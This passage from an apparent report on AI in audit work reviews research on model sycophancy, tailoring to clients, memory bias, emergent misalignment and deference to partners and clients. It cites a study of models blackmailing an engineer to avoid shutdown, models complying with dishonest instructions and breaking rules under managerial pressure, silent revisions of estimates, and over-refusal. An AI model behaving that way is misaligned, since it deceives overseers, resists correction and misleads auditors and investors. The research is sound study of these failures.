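A vendor can train a model to resist pressure on well-known tests, but an audit firm needs it to resist during a dispute over bad debts, which probably looks quite different from those tests. Anthropic researchers studied this problem with another kind of misconduct in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). Their test used fictional dilemmas in which a model could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar scenes in which an AI system behaved well reduced misconduct on the test only from 22% to 15%. When the training examples also explained the reasons for behaving well, misconduct fell to about 3%.

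More training of this kind pushed the rate lower still, but improved the model's behaviour in other situations much less. Training on a far smaller set of conversations, in which users faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave them thoughtful advice, worked better. It removed nearly all the misconduct on the test, though the conversations looked nothing like the test, and the model also did better in a broader audit of its behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training directly on a test can make a problem harder to detect without making it much rarer. If the same holds for sycophancy, a vendor's good score on a public test is weak evidence of how its model will behave in audits, especially if the vendor trained on similar questions.

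Other results are mixed. Kutasov and colleagues also improved behaviour by training on documents about Claude's principles and stories about admirable AI systems. But in OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, a model trained on documents about well-behaved AI scored about the same in realistic tests as one trained on documents about badly behaved AI. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents devise training methods against ten specific faults, including sycophancy. The best methods also worked in longer conversations, on larger models and on a test the agents had not trained for.

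Anthropic is still studying how its training carries over to new situations. In December, Lindsey (2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*) wrote that the company increasingly needs interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, to anticipate how training will shape its models and to catch misconduct as it happens. Lindsey also reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. An engagement partner who relies on a model's written reasoning to find out why it accepted the wholesaler's £1.1 million may therefore learn less from it as models improve.

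## What happens when a model is tailored to one client?

A vendor's general-purpose model has learned much about accounting but nothing about the wholesaler with the late-paying customers. The audit firm can tailor the model to this client in five ways: fine-tune it on papers from earlier audits, let it retrieve the client's policies, describe the client in the system prompt, give it a memory that lasts between conversations, or retrain it on people's responses to its alerts. The firm makes the final decision on all five, but the client supplies much of the material, so each can also introduce the client's view of its own accounts into the model.

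### Why firms tailor their tools

An auditor has to know the client's business, because the same entry can be routine in one company and alarming in another. The FRC's 2023 guidance, *Addressing Exceptions in the use of Audit Data Analytics*, gives the example of a tool that flags any sale without a matching entry in cash or customer debts. If the client accepts gift cards, the tool flags every sale paid with one. The FRC considers it reasonable to add gift cards to the expected matches and run the tool again, though the auditor may then need evidence about the gift card balance too. The guidance covers simpler data tools, not AI, but AI tools have the same problem.

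*Machine learning for journal entry testing* (Gronewald, Scherer and Mehdiyev, 2026) compared nine AI detectors that look for unusual entries in a company's ledger. One test ledger was artificial and had 102,429 entries, including 850 that were suspicious by design. For five of the detectors, 96 to 99 of the 100 highest-ranked entries were legitimate ones that involved rarely used accounts. Conventional tests can also produce many false alarms, according to *Anomaly Detection in General Ledger Data* (2026).

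Local knowledge can also reveal errors that a generic tool misses. In the artificial ledger, 20 entries settled the wrong kind of transaction, and no detector ranked more than one of them among its first 1,000 entries. Gronewald and colleagues measured how much each settling entry differed from the original in user, text and amount. This comparison ranked all 20 among the first 1,000. It relied partly on a pattern in that ledger, where the same person normally records an invoice and its payment. Real companies often want different people to record them, so a change of user would mean little there.

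### Training on past files

When a firm fine-tunes a model on past audits, it chooses which audit papers to use, and its own staff or the vendor runs the training. Suppose the firm uses five years of papers on the wholesaler, each pairing the overdue debts with the auditor's conclusion. Every year the auditors accepted a loss rate of 20% on the oldest debts. Training makes the model more likely to repeat that conclusion, so it will tend to call 20% reasonable even when payment records point to 40%.

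The audit papers record what earlier auditors accepted, which may differ from what was true. If the auditors missed an error, the file shows a clean result, and the training treats that result as correct. The small concessions that Moore and colleagues described would also become examples of acceptable accounting, so the client would influence the model without working on it directly.

Human auditors inherit habits too. Zimmerman and Womack (2025), both practitioners, complain in *Test Journal Entries Like It's 2025 (Not 1990)* that many of their colleagues still use test criteria that nobody has ever challenged. But a new team member can ask why the rate is 20% and look for the reason in the file. Fine-tuning stores the habit in the model's numerical settings, where nobody can easily trace it to the papers it came from.

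The firm can reduce this bias by choosing different examples. It could pair old debts with what customers eventually paid, and give extra weight to cases in which auditors required a correction. Or it could train the model on auditing in general. In *AuditWen*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a model on about 30,000 examples built from public sources such as textbooks, laws and audit cases. A model trained this way learns auditing methods without picking up one company's habits, but it also learns nothing about that company.

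In IESBA's *Potential Ethics Impact on the Behavior of PAs*, people the board consulted stressed that firms should return or delete a client's data when the work is done. But deleting past files does not undo a model's training on them, so the client's influence on the model can remain after its data is deleted.

### Policies and standing instructions

Retrieval leaves the model unchanged. The firm decides which documents the software can search, but the client writes many of them. Huang and colleagues point out that an internal auditor may judge a problem by the company's control manual, while an outside auditor applies the law. A model given only the manual may apply the wrong standard.

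Suppose the wholesaler's credit policy treats a debt as not yet due whenever the customer asks for more time. When the customer who owes £1.5 million asks, the debt moves from the 20% group to the 0.5% group, and the allowance for it falls from £300,000 to £7,500. If the search returns the credit policy but not the accounting standard, the model may confirm that the managers followed their policy without checking whether the policy is acceptable. The firm can find this fault by listing the passages the model received and correct it by always supplying the standard as well.

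The firm can use the system prompt to give the model facts about the client or opinions of it. "Many of this client's customers pay late in winter" is a fact that the model can check against the bank receipts. "The finance team is experienced and its estimates have proved reliable" is an opinion of the people whose estimates the model will assess. An honest auditor who has worked with the client for years could easily write that opinion into the prompt, and it would then apply to every debt the model looks at.

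### What a memory keeps

Memory software extracts short notes from conversations, stores them and adds them to later prompts. The firm decides whether to use it, but the software's maker largely determines what it saves. The notes come from what the auditors say, including anything they repeat from the client.

Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, tested three commercial memory systems. They generated conversations in which a user expressed a mistaken belief about a scientific, medical or moral question, then asked a model the question. They measured how often a model that had been right on its own switched to the user's wrong answer. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 switched on 5.7% of the moral questions when it had the whole conversation, and on 18% to 41% when it had notes from a memory system instead, depending on the system. On scientific and medical questions, the rate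 rose only from 1.1% to between 2.6% and 3.7%.

Bensal and colleagues mainly blame the extraction step, which tends to keep the user's claim and drop the assistant's correction. With one system, the rate on moral questions was 44% when the assistant had supported the mistaken belief and 42% when it had criticised it. The rate fell to 7% when the user had admitted the mistake. Memory could also help when the user was right and the model had been wrong. On moral questions, the stored conversation then led the model to the right answer 72% to 87% of the time.

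In an audit, this could turn a client's claim into background knowledge. Suppose an auditor tells the model in October that, according to the finance director, the largest late payer always settles by spring, and the model replies that the customer failed to do so last year. If the software saves only the auditor's statement, the January memo on bad debts will start from the finance director's claim. The size of this effect in audits is unknown because the test questions included no accounting estimates. But estimates leave more room for argument than science questions, which is a reason to expect more than a small change.

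Results from real conversations vary by model. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), Jain, Park and colleagues collected two weeks of chatbot use from 38 students, then asked several models for advice on personal disputes. Adding a memory profile of the user increased excessive agreement by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro and 33% in Claude Sonnet 4, but made no significant difference in GPT 5.1. An audit firm would have to test the combination of model and memory software it plans to use.

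### Who answers the alerts?

Auditors often ask the client's staff about flagged entries, since they are likely to know why an entry looks odd. This becomes risky if the audit firm uses their answers to retrain the tool. In an invented example, a ledger has 10,000 entries, of which 50 are wrong. The tool flags 400 entries, including 40 of the errors. The client's staff rightly dismiss the 360 false alarms but also dismiss 25 of the 40 real errors as explained. The firm then retrains the tool on these answers.

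| | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Entries flagged | 400 | 120 |
| Errors caught | 40 | 18 |
| Errors missed | 10 | 32 |
| Precision (share of flagged entries that are wrong) | 10% | 15% |
| Share of all errors caught | 80% | 36% |
| Checking time, at 15 minutes per alert | 100 hours | 30 hours |

The tool now seems better to anyone who looks only at its alerts, because it wastes less time and a larger share of its alerts are real errors. The 22 additional errors it misses do not appear on any list. The improvement looks even larger if the firm also relies on the staff's answers to measure precision. At first the staff confirmed 15 of 400 alerts, or just under 4%. If they confirm 14 of the 120 new ones, the figure is almost 12%.

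This can happen even if the staff sincerely believe their explanations, since the person who explains an entry may be the one who got it wrong. A dishonest manager could also use the same process to teach the tool which entries to ignore.

Feedback can narrow a tool's search even when every answer is correct. In another experiment on the artificial ledger, Gronewald and colleagues had a detector present 25 entries at a time, told it which were suspicious, and retrained it after each batch. After 100 entries it had found 68 suspicious ones on average, compared with 40 for the same procedure without feedback. But it found only three of the ledger's eight kinds of suspicious entry on average, about as many as without feedback. The detector had become better at finding what reviewers had already confirmed, and a single kind made up 79% to 91% of the finds in each of the three runs.

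Similar problems occur in other fields. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a review of tools that warn companies of cyberattacks, finds that the field still lacks a formal, auditable way to feed analysts' dismissals of alerts back into a detector without creating blind spots, including ones an attacker could control. In fraud detection, the feedback problem can lead to false alarms rather than missed attacks. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) describes systems whose operators never learn whether a transaction they classed as fraud was honest, so later models learn from the false alarms of earlier ones.

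Auditors are less likely to follow up on red flags from a data test they didn't help develop, according to AlphaGalileo's *Study Finds Blind Spot for Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests*. If a central team or a vendor tailors the tool, the auditors on the job may therefore take its remaining alerts less seriously.

### Side effects of narrow training

Fine-tuning can also change behaviour unrelated to the training examples. In a 2025 experiment, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with insecure code and no warning. The model then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, such as suggesting violence as a way to make money quickly. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), training on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching, did not cause it.

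OpenAI researchers found the same effect with bad advice on health, law, personal finance and other subjects (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). Subtly wrong advice did slightly more damage than obviously wrong advice. The researchers attribute the effect to the many kinds of character a model learns to imitate during pre-training, including malicious and sarcastic ones. Bad advice is more typical of those characters, so training on it also strengthens their other traits.

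Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) later measured the effect more broadly in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They fine-tuned eight models on 13 harmful or incorrect datasets and tested them on subjects outside the training data. On a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible behaviour, the average shift was 0.23 across eight kinds of misconduct and 0.13 for sycophancy. Training on correct answers, in most cases to the same questions, produced shifts close to zero. The two newest models changed least, though for one of them this may be because the training method reached too little of the model.

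Most client files resemble the correct datasets much more than the harmful ones. In the mixtures that Wang and colleagues tested, broad misconduct appeared once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad, and few audit files are likely to be wrong that often. Training on ordinary text written by people mostly did not cause such misconduct, and a few hundred good examples were enough to reverse it. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found the effect less robust than earlier work implied, with some results depending on details as minor as answer length.

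A smaller share of bad examples may still cause harmful behavior when a prompt resembles them. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model behaved well on ordinary questions, but when the researchers mentioned the sea or fishing, it gave harmful answers to some questions up to 8.7% of the time. In another test, a model trained on a mixture with 5% insecure code still misbehaved when the prompt asked for answers in a programming format.

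A firm that fine-tunes a model on audit papers will use it on very similar papers, so a general safety test could miss a problem that appears only in audits. A more informative test would give the original and the tailored model the same audit questions, including some that earlier auditors got wrong. None of these experiments used audit files, and they mostly tested for dramatic misconduct. For a model trained on the wholesaler's papers, the likelier danger is that it learns to accept a 20% loss rate.

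### Knowing a client and depending on it

The FRC's guidance on data tools suggests that whether a change to a tool's settings is sound depends on the reason for it. The FRC accepts changes when the auditor has analysed the flagged items, discussed them with management and understood why they arose. It does not generally accept changes made to cut the workload, to match last year's number of flags, or to hide the effects of poor data.

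An auditor can know a client well without depending on it, as long as the auditor treats the client's explanations as leads to check against other evidence, not as proof. In the gift-card example, management may well be the first to explain the flagged sales, but the auditor can then test the gift card balance. In the invented ledger, the staff's explanations went into the training data unchecked, so the tool would have changed in the same way even if all 25 had been false.

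The distinction applies to the other methods too. A firm can tell a model that one customer owes half of the oldest debt, because that can be checked against the ledger. It should be much more careful about supplying a conclusion, such as that last year's allowance was adequate, unless it also supplies what the customers later paid. When the tool raises an alert, the client can explain it, but the auditor should look at the evidence before deciding what the tool learns from the explanation.

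A firm that has already retrained its tool can check the alerts that disappeared. In the invented example, if all 120 new alerts were also among the original 400, the 280 alerts that disappeared contain 22 errors, and a random sample of 50 of them would contain about four. A random sample of 200 from all 9,880 entries the new version does not flag would contain fewer than one error on average, so it could easily contain none.

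## Do AI auditors give way to the client or to the firm that employs them?

A client can influence a model's judgment without changing its training data or its alerts. The client's finance chief can tell the auditors that their estimate is wrong, and the engagement partner can tell the model the same thing. If the model changes its figure when neither has offered new evidence, it is responding to the person rather than the facts.

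### A simulated senior associate

Wang (2026) tested how models respond to such unsupported challenges in *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* Each model played a senior associate on the audit of a fictional manufacturer. Senior associates do much of the detailed audit work and report to managers and partners. The model received two years of figures for one account, the audit team's expectation, and management's explanation of why the recorded figure was lower. It then gave its own estimate, rated the risk of misstatement, and chose what to do next, such as escalating the matter to a manager or partner. The instructions did not mention pressure or independence.

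The six cases covered bad debts, obsolete stock and warranty claims, with one case for each where management's figure was far from the audit team's and one where it was close. In one case, management had set aside $850,000 for bad debts, while the audit team expected $1.9 million to $2.0 million. The model received management's explanation in every trial, and in half of them it also received three documents from management: a signed agreement, a schedule of events after the year-end and an approval memo.

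Wang used twelve settings, each a model with a set amount of reasoning (text the model writes before answering). They included OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Sol and Luna, with Sol at three levels of reasoning, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. Two smaller open models, Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8, each ran with reasoning on and off.

Every setting produced 36 first estimates, which Wang then challenged in separate conversations. In the basic message, someone disagreed with the estimate, called it too high or too low, offered no further information and asked the model to reconsider. That person was one of four people:

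- the engagement partner
- another senior associate on the same team
- a senior associate from another firm, who was reviewing the quality of the audit
- the client's chief financial officer (CFO)

A neutral message asked the model only to confirm or revise its answer, to show how far estimates drift without a challenge. Counting variations in wording, the experiment paired each first estimate with 21 messages and produced 9,050 second answers after a few exclusions.

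To compare cases of different sizes, Wang put every estimate on a scale where 0 is management's recorded figure and 100 is the midpoint of the audit team's expectation. In the bad-debt case, 0 is $850,000 and 100 is $1.95 million, so each point is worth $11,000. For the wholesaler, 0 would be the managers' £1.1 million and 100 the auditor's £1.7 million, so each point would be worth £6,000. The scale measures how far a model's estimate moved, but not whether it became more accurate, because the cases have no correct answer and the audit team could be wrong.

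Before any challenge, the models mostly discounted management's explanation when nothing confirmed it and gave weight to documents, broadly as auditing standards require. With only management's explanation, every GPT-6 setting averaged 100 and the others averaged between 83 and 97. Adding the three documents lowered the average in every setting, for example to 30 for Astra, 44 for Opus and 87 for Haiku, though the drop for Qwen without reasoning was not statistically significant.

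### Whose objections moved the estimate

The table gives the average change in points after a basic challenge for nine of the twelve settings. Negative numbers are moves towards management's figure. The percentages show the share of estimates that changed in either direction.

| Setting | Partner says "too high" | Partner says "too low" | CFO says "too high" | CFO says "too low" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
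| GPT-6 Astra | 0 (0%) | +8 (8%) | 0 (0%) | 0 (0%) |
| GPT-6 Sol, low reasoning | 0 (0%) | +14 (36%) | 0 (0%) | +3 (6%) |
| GPT-6 Luna | −7 (17%) | +16 (94%) | 0 (0%) | 0 (3%) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −4 (11%) | +10 (44%) | 0 (0%) | 0 (0%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −20 (75%) | +30 (100%) | 0 (0%) | 0 (0%) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | −32 (94%) | +30 (100%) | −12 (42%) | +4 (33%) |
| Gemma 4, no reasoning | −52 (100%) | +39 (100%) | 0 (0%) | +2 (6%) |
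| Gemma 4, reasoning | −59 (100%) | +77 (100%) | +3 (8%) | +71 (100%) |
| Qwen3.8, reasoning | −41 (92%) | +33 (100%) | −6 (33%) | +9 (19%) |

When the CFO of a client that had recorded too small an allowance asked the auditor to lower its estimate, none of the five GPT-6 settings did so, and neither did Opus or Sonnet. Because this never happened in their 252 combined trials, the true rate is very likely below 2%. Haiku lowered its estimate in about one trial in three, the two Qwen settings in about one in four, and Gemma almost never. Both Qwen settings also changed at least 40% of their estimates after the neutral message, so their results are harder to interpret.

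The partner had much more influence than the CFO. Compared with the neutral message, the partner's challenge significantly shifted the average estimate in nine of the twelve settings. The difference was clearest for Sonnet, which did not respond to the CFO's complaint at all. When the partner made the same complaint in the same words, Sonnet changed three-quarters of its estimates and moved 20 points towards management on average.

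The senior associate on the same team shifted the average in seven settings, but only three of those results remain significant after a stricter correction for running twelve tests. Wang could not distinguish the associate's effect from the partner's in Opus or in four of the five GPT-6 settings. Rank made a much larger difference in Sonnet, whose answers almost never shifted in response to the associate.

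The outside reviewer also shifted the average in seven settings, and the effect was never significantly smaller than the colleague's. Being outside the firm therefore can't explain why the models ignored the CFO. Wang concludes that the models distinguish people with a stake in the result from people without one. But everyone who moved the models easily was an auditor, so the models may instead give special weight to auditors. A challenge from someone who is neither an auditor nor an interested party, such as a retired banker, would help separate the two explanations.

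The models' written explanations seldom reveal this influence. When a model kept its estimate, it usually pointed out that the challenge contained no new evidence. When it changed the estimate, it usually worked out the new figure from the case materials and did not mention the challenger, so someone who read only the final memo would not see that the change was a response to the partner's remark.

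### Models that move only towards caution

Most of the settings fall into two groups. The GPT-6 models and Opus almost always moved their estimates upwards, towards a larger allowance and lower profit. Sonnet, Haiku, Gemma and Qwen with reasoning moved theirs in whichever direction the challenger wanted. Qwen without reasoning fits neither group, since it tended to lower its estimate whatever the partner said. Neither size nor reasoning explains the split between the two groups, since Sol behaved similarly at all three levels of reasoning, and Opus differed from Sonnet and Haiku, which come from the same vendor.

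A model that moves only upwards protects investors against inflated profits, but it can still move away from what good evidence supports. Sol at low reasoning started at 100 without the documents and 71 with them, an average of about 86. When the partner said "too low" without explaining why, the average rose by 14 points to almost 100, so on average the remark cancelled the effect of a signed agreement and two other documents.

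Excessive caution is also a recognised fault in other tests. Chang (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment*, found that a Claude Haiku model rejected 60% of valid causal links in the simplest category of question. The equivalent in an audit would be to demand corrections that the evidence does not justify, leaving the client with higher fees and misstated profit.

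A cautious estimate can also suit the client. In a very good year, managers may want an allowance that is too large so that they can release the excess into profit in a bad year. Wang's cases did not test this, because management had always recorded less than the audit team expected. But Gemma with reasoning, whose estimate barely moved when the CFO asked for a smaller allowance, raised it every time the CFO asked for a larger one. Sol without reasoning raised its estimate in 22% of such trials. These models might therefore give way to a client that has a reason to understate profit.

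### Job offers and promotions

In some versions of the message, the challenger also hinted at a reward. The partner mentioned that the promotion round was near and "your name is the front runner". The CFO said that the company had been impressed with the model's work and would soon recruit an associate controller. For comparison, other versions contained an irrelevant remark of similar length, such as that a meeting had moved to Thursday.

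Neither hint made the models give way more in any setting. On average, the hints reduced movement towards the challenger's view by 5.8 points compared with the irrelevant remark. They also made models 41 percentage points more likely to escalate the matter and 59 percentage points more likely to describe a threat to independence.

The models reacted more strongly to the client's hint of a job than to the partner's hint of a promotion. Opus named the job as a threat in every trial and escalated it in 97%, but never called the promotion a threat. Sonnet named the job in 89% of trials and the promotion in 4%. Wang notes that the profession's code lists employment with a client as a threat but does not treat an ordinary promotion as one. But under the code, making a promotion depend on improper accounting counts as intimidation. The partner never stated such a condition, but did mention the promotion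 in the same message as the request to reconsider.

These results are weaker evidence of integrity than they may appear. Both hints praised the model, and an early version of the partner's irrelevant remark, which said that the working papers were in good order, also reduced yielding. Compared with that remark, the hints made a significant difference in only four settings. The more basic problem is that a model cannot take a job as an associate controller, so the experiment shows that models recognise a familiar kind of improper offer, not that they would resist something that does influence them, such as the approval of the person they are answering.

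### Human auditors under the same pressures

Human auditors also give way to their superiors. In an experiment by Lord and DeZoort that Wang summarises, pressure from a superior made auditors more willing to sign off on a materially misstated balance, but pressure from peers had no significant effect. Many of the models did give way to a peer. However, the tests also used different kinds of peer pressure, since the human participants learned what their peers considered normal, whereas the models received a direct request.

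The contrast is sharper for clients. In other studies that Wang reviews, client pressure reduced the corrections auditors proposed, and auditors who felt closer to the client proposed smaller ones. But very strong pressure led some auditors to propose larger corrections, and intimidation by a client made auditors think more sceptically. Research on career concerns is also mixed. One study found that they made auditors more conservative about important clients.

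On this evidence, the best models resist a client's unsupported disagreement at least as well as people do. However, Wang did not test human auditors on the same cases, so the size of any difference is unknown. Human auditors also deal with clients over months, while the models received a single message from the CFO.

The closest evidence that directly compares people and models concerns simple cheating. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) asked people to write instructions for someone else who would report die rolls or taxable income. The writers earned more money if the reported roll was higher or the reported income was lower. The researchers then gave the instructions to four models and to human participants whom they paid to comply. When the instructions called for complete dishonesty, people complied about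 25% to 40% of the time, while the models complied about 60% of the time in the tax task and 95% in the die-roll task.

The models date from 2023 and 2024, and reporting a die roll has little in common with judging an allowance. But the instructions came from the person delegating the work, as they would from an audit firm, and not from an outsider with an interest in the result. Many people refused that person's dishonest request even though refusing cost them money. A junior auditor can likewise report a partner or refuse to change a figure, and the models in this study offered less of that protection.

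### When the client has an argument

In a real dispute, the finance director would give reasons, and would probably give more if those failed. Wang deliberately left out arguments because they would have mixed pressure with information. The experiment also covers only one fictional client and one challenge at a time, and its results are specific to the model versions tested. They therefore show that several models can ignore a client who merely complains, which is the easiest case.

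In a post on Strange Loop Canon, Rohit Krishnan described a harder test, using 150 decisions about purchases, exceptions to access rules and the disclosure of AI models' weaknesses. One AI system made each decision and another audited it against a policy. Krishnan designed each case so that the evidence fell slightly short of what the policy required. The auditor first reached a private verdict. In most versions of the test, the audited system could then reply before the auditor gave a final verdict.

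In one case, the audited system wanted to certify an AI model that had passed its overall test but performed worse for small businesses. The policy required the company to disclose such a weakness or have an approved plan for dealing with it. The auditor objected that the file left it unclear whether the company had met this requirement. The audited system admitted the gap but argued that certification would be reasonable if the company disclosed the weakness and ran follow-up tests.

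In 12% of cases, an auditor that had first objected to a decision later approved it, often with caveats, although the reply contained no new evidence. Krishnan calls this "caveat laundering", because the auditor turns the missing evidence into a caveat and then treats the caveat as permission to approve. In an audit memo, the auditor might write, "The allowance is reasonable, subject to monitoring of the customer's new financing." This sounds careful, but the auditor has approved the managers' figure before anyone has read the financing agreement.

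A reminder to stay independent and not to accept confidence, urgency or polish in place of evidence reduced the rate to 4%. The remaining failures all involved disclosure of AI models' weaknesses, where the audited system could aim its reply at the point the auditor had left open. Without a reply, auditors wrongly approved none of 25 cases. That sample is small, but if the true rate without a reply had also been 12%, the chance of seeing no wrong approvals would have been only about one in 25.

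Krishnan acknowledges that changing one's mind without new evidence is not always a mistake. Suppose the auditor has applied the 40% loss rate to a debt that is only 60 days late. If the wholesaler's managers point this out using documents the auditor already has, the auditor should correct the estimate. A model that refused every such argument would be stubborn rather than independent. Krishnan's cases avoid this problem because the decisions lacked support from the start, but an auditor in a live dispute does not know in advance whether a decision is supported.

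### Claims inside the documents

A client's claim can also reach the model as part of the evidence. In *Persuaded, Not Informed*, Balakavi (2026) gave models transcripts of sales calls and asked whether each deal could go ahead. In 31 cases, a sales representative said the order fitted the customer's budget or timetable, but the company's price list or installation policy showed otherwise. Seven models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5, accepted the deal in 87% to 97% of these cases.

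The models were given only the transcript, so they could not have calculated the true price. They should have left the question open, but they accepted an assurance from someone with a stake in the outcome as fact. When one small model was given the company's records, it wrongly flagged many sound deals, and its accuracy fell from 41% to 18%. The paper recommends having ordinary code do the calculation. The study is small, and Balakavi works for a company that sells software based on that approach.

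The models in Wang's experiment gave much less weight to management's explanation when nothing supported it. Playing auditors may have made them more suspicious, and they could also compare the explanation with the audit team's expectation. The models that read the sales calls had no competing figure. If the lack of one explains the difference, a client's claim will be most persuasive when the audit team has not formed its own expectation, for example with a new product that has no sales history.

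The way a claim's source is labeled can also affect whether a model accepts the claim. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar (2026) added a note from a "verified source" that endorsed a wrong answer. In seven of eight models, the note reversed 45% to 88% of correct answers. Kumar also found that deferring to sources and agreeing with users rely on partly separate processes inside the models, so training a model to resist one does not necessarily protect it against the other. An audit system that labels uploaded files as "verified" could therefore give a client's memo more influence than the client's CFO would have in conversation.

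Wang's first estimates support the same conclusion. The CFO's complaint had no effect on Opus, but the three documents lowered its average from 93 to 44. Sound documents should change an auditor's mind, but all three came through management, and the models could not confirm the agreement with the other party or trace the memo to its author. A client that wanted to influence Opus would do better to prepare convincing documents than to argue.

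### How the firm puts the question

An auditor can also influence a model's answer by how they word the request. In *Reporting Under Pressure*, Balani and Panda (2026) gave a model summaries of statistical results with one of four instructions: be neutral, be honest, be brutally critical, or look hard for signs of a meaningful result. When the data showed a real effect, the neutral instruction never led the model to the wrong conclusion, but the critical one made it doubt the effect in 97% of responses. When a study was too small to settle the question, the instruction to look for a meaningful result led to a wrong conclusion every time. Most of those responses overstated the evidence that there was no effect, although the user seemed to want the opposite.

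The critical instruction told the model to ignore positive interpretations, so part of the 97% comes from the model following that instruction. The kind of data also mattered. When a separate factor clearly explained the apparent effect, no instruction changed the model's conclusion, although the critical one still made its tone harsher. *RAudit* (Chang and Geng, 2026) likewise found that social pressure made older models abandon correct answers on 30.1% of questions about cause and effect, but on only 2.1% of arithmetic questions. An allowance for bad debts involves both kinds of work, and pressure is less likely to change the sum of the overdue invoices than the judgment about whether a customer will pay.

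A model can also draw a different conclusion from nearly the same estimates when its instructions change. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) had two AI agents test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, with 20 runs per agent under each set of instructions. Under neutral instructions, Claude Code found support for the hypothesis in 10% of runs. When the researchers told it to explore defensible methods and select the results closest to the hypothesis, it found support in 90%, although its statistical estimates hardly changed. The same change in instructions raised the rate for OpenAI's Codex only from 15% to 25%.

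In most of the runs where Claude Code changed its verdict, it had left out a rule for deciding what would count as support, rather than lowering a stated standard of proof. An audit model could similarly report a £0.6 million gap in the wholesaler's allowance correctly, then call the allowance reasonable without saying how large a gap would be too large. A reviewer who checked only the arithmetic would miss this omission.

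Telling the agents that they were social scientists who believed the hypothesis had much less effect than telling them to look for support. Claude Code's rate rose from 10% to 25%, which could be chance. For an audit firm, this suggests that a partner's known opinion may matter less than a request for "the strongest case for management's figure". Such a request can be a legitimate way to prepare for a meeting, but the resulting text risks ending up in the file as the model's overall conclusion.

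### Who pays, and whom the model follows

The client pays the firm, and the firm pays the vendor for the model. Sonnet and Gemma deferred to the partner, as one would expect of models trained to please their users. But the partner has to keep the client's business. If the partner gives way to the client, the client can indirectly influence any model that defers to the partner.

Suppose a model estimates the wholesaler's allowance at £1.7 million, and the finance director replies that this is too high. Sonnet would probably keep its estimate. The finance director then calls the partner and hints at changing auditors, and the partner tells the model that its estimate is too high. If each model moved by its average in Wang's cases, Sonnet would move 20 points, to £1.58 million, and Gemma with reasoning would move 59 points, to about £1.35 million, more than halfway to the managers' figure.

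Tests that use only direct pressure from clients will miss client influence that reaches the model through the audit partner. Suppose a model scores perfectly on such a test, but changes its estimate in 75% of disputes in which the partner passes on the client's view without evidence. If the partner does this in 20 of every 100 disputes, the client's view changes the model's estimate in 15 of every 100.

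Research on other office work supports the concern about employers. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models choose a supplier for a company. The instructions mentioned an environmental regulation, but the cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800. When the regulation was worded as a command and nothing else weighed against it, ten models followed it every time. The researchers then worded the regulation more neutrally and added pressure from within the company. A manager's permission to use any supplier reduced compliance to zero in 15 of 48 combinations of model and fine. When the company's board had a policy of cutting costs, five models, including Gemma 4, complied at most 4% of the time.

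A deadline had an even stronger effect. In tests with a small, unlikely fine and no extra instruction to obey the law, an urgent request reduced every model's compliance to 9% or less. Audits also have fixed deadlines, and a client can create urgency by delivering its documents late. None of these tests involved financial accounts, and the neutral wording may have made the regulation seem optional. But the pressure came from the organisation using the model, and an audit firm would be in the same position.

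A partner who wants to please a client can overrule the model, but the model's deference still matters because an override leaves a visible disagreement in the file. If the model estimates £1.7 million and the partner accepts £1.1 million, the file shows both figures and the partner has to explain the difference. The partner may know something about the client that the model does not. But if the model lowers its own estimate to £1.1 million, the file shows agreement, with a new calculation to support it. An inspector would then have less reason to ask questions, and the firm could even present the model's figure as independent confirmation of the partner's view.

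Some models largely resist client pressure passed on by a partner when the client wants a lower estimate, which is the direction that most often worries regulators. When the partner called the estimate too high, Astra never changed it, and Opus changed its estimate no more often than after the neutral message. A partner under pressure could even use such a model as support against the client. The same models are less reliable when the client wants a larger allowance, because a partner who passes on that request is asking for the kind of change they accept most readily.

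In Wang's experiment, the partner never mentioned the client's wishes, so it is unknown whether Sonnet would have resisted a message from the partner saying that the CFO was unhappy with the estimate. The CFO did not sway Sonnet, which suggests that it might have resisted. In that case, a partner who wanted a lower figure would be more likely to get it by not mentioning the client.

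## Can a model fairly check work that the same model produced?

A model may have produced the wholesaler's £1.1 million allowance. In the late 2025 speech *Artificial Intelligence and Cryptocurrency*, a PCAOB board member cited press reports that some companies planned to have AI write the first draft of their financial statements as early as 2026. Only a few vendors sell the leading models, so the firm may check an allowance with the same model that produced it.

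This creates two dangers. The model may judge the managers' memo too kindly because the memo resembles its own writing, a bias researchers call self-preference. It may also miss the same error twice. Suppose the late-paying customer's financing agreement allows the lender to withdraw in March. If the model overlooked that clause when it drafted the memo, it may overlook it again when it reads the agreement for the auditor. Hiding the memo from the model would prevent self-preference, but the model could still miss the clause.

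### Do models prefer their own writing?

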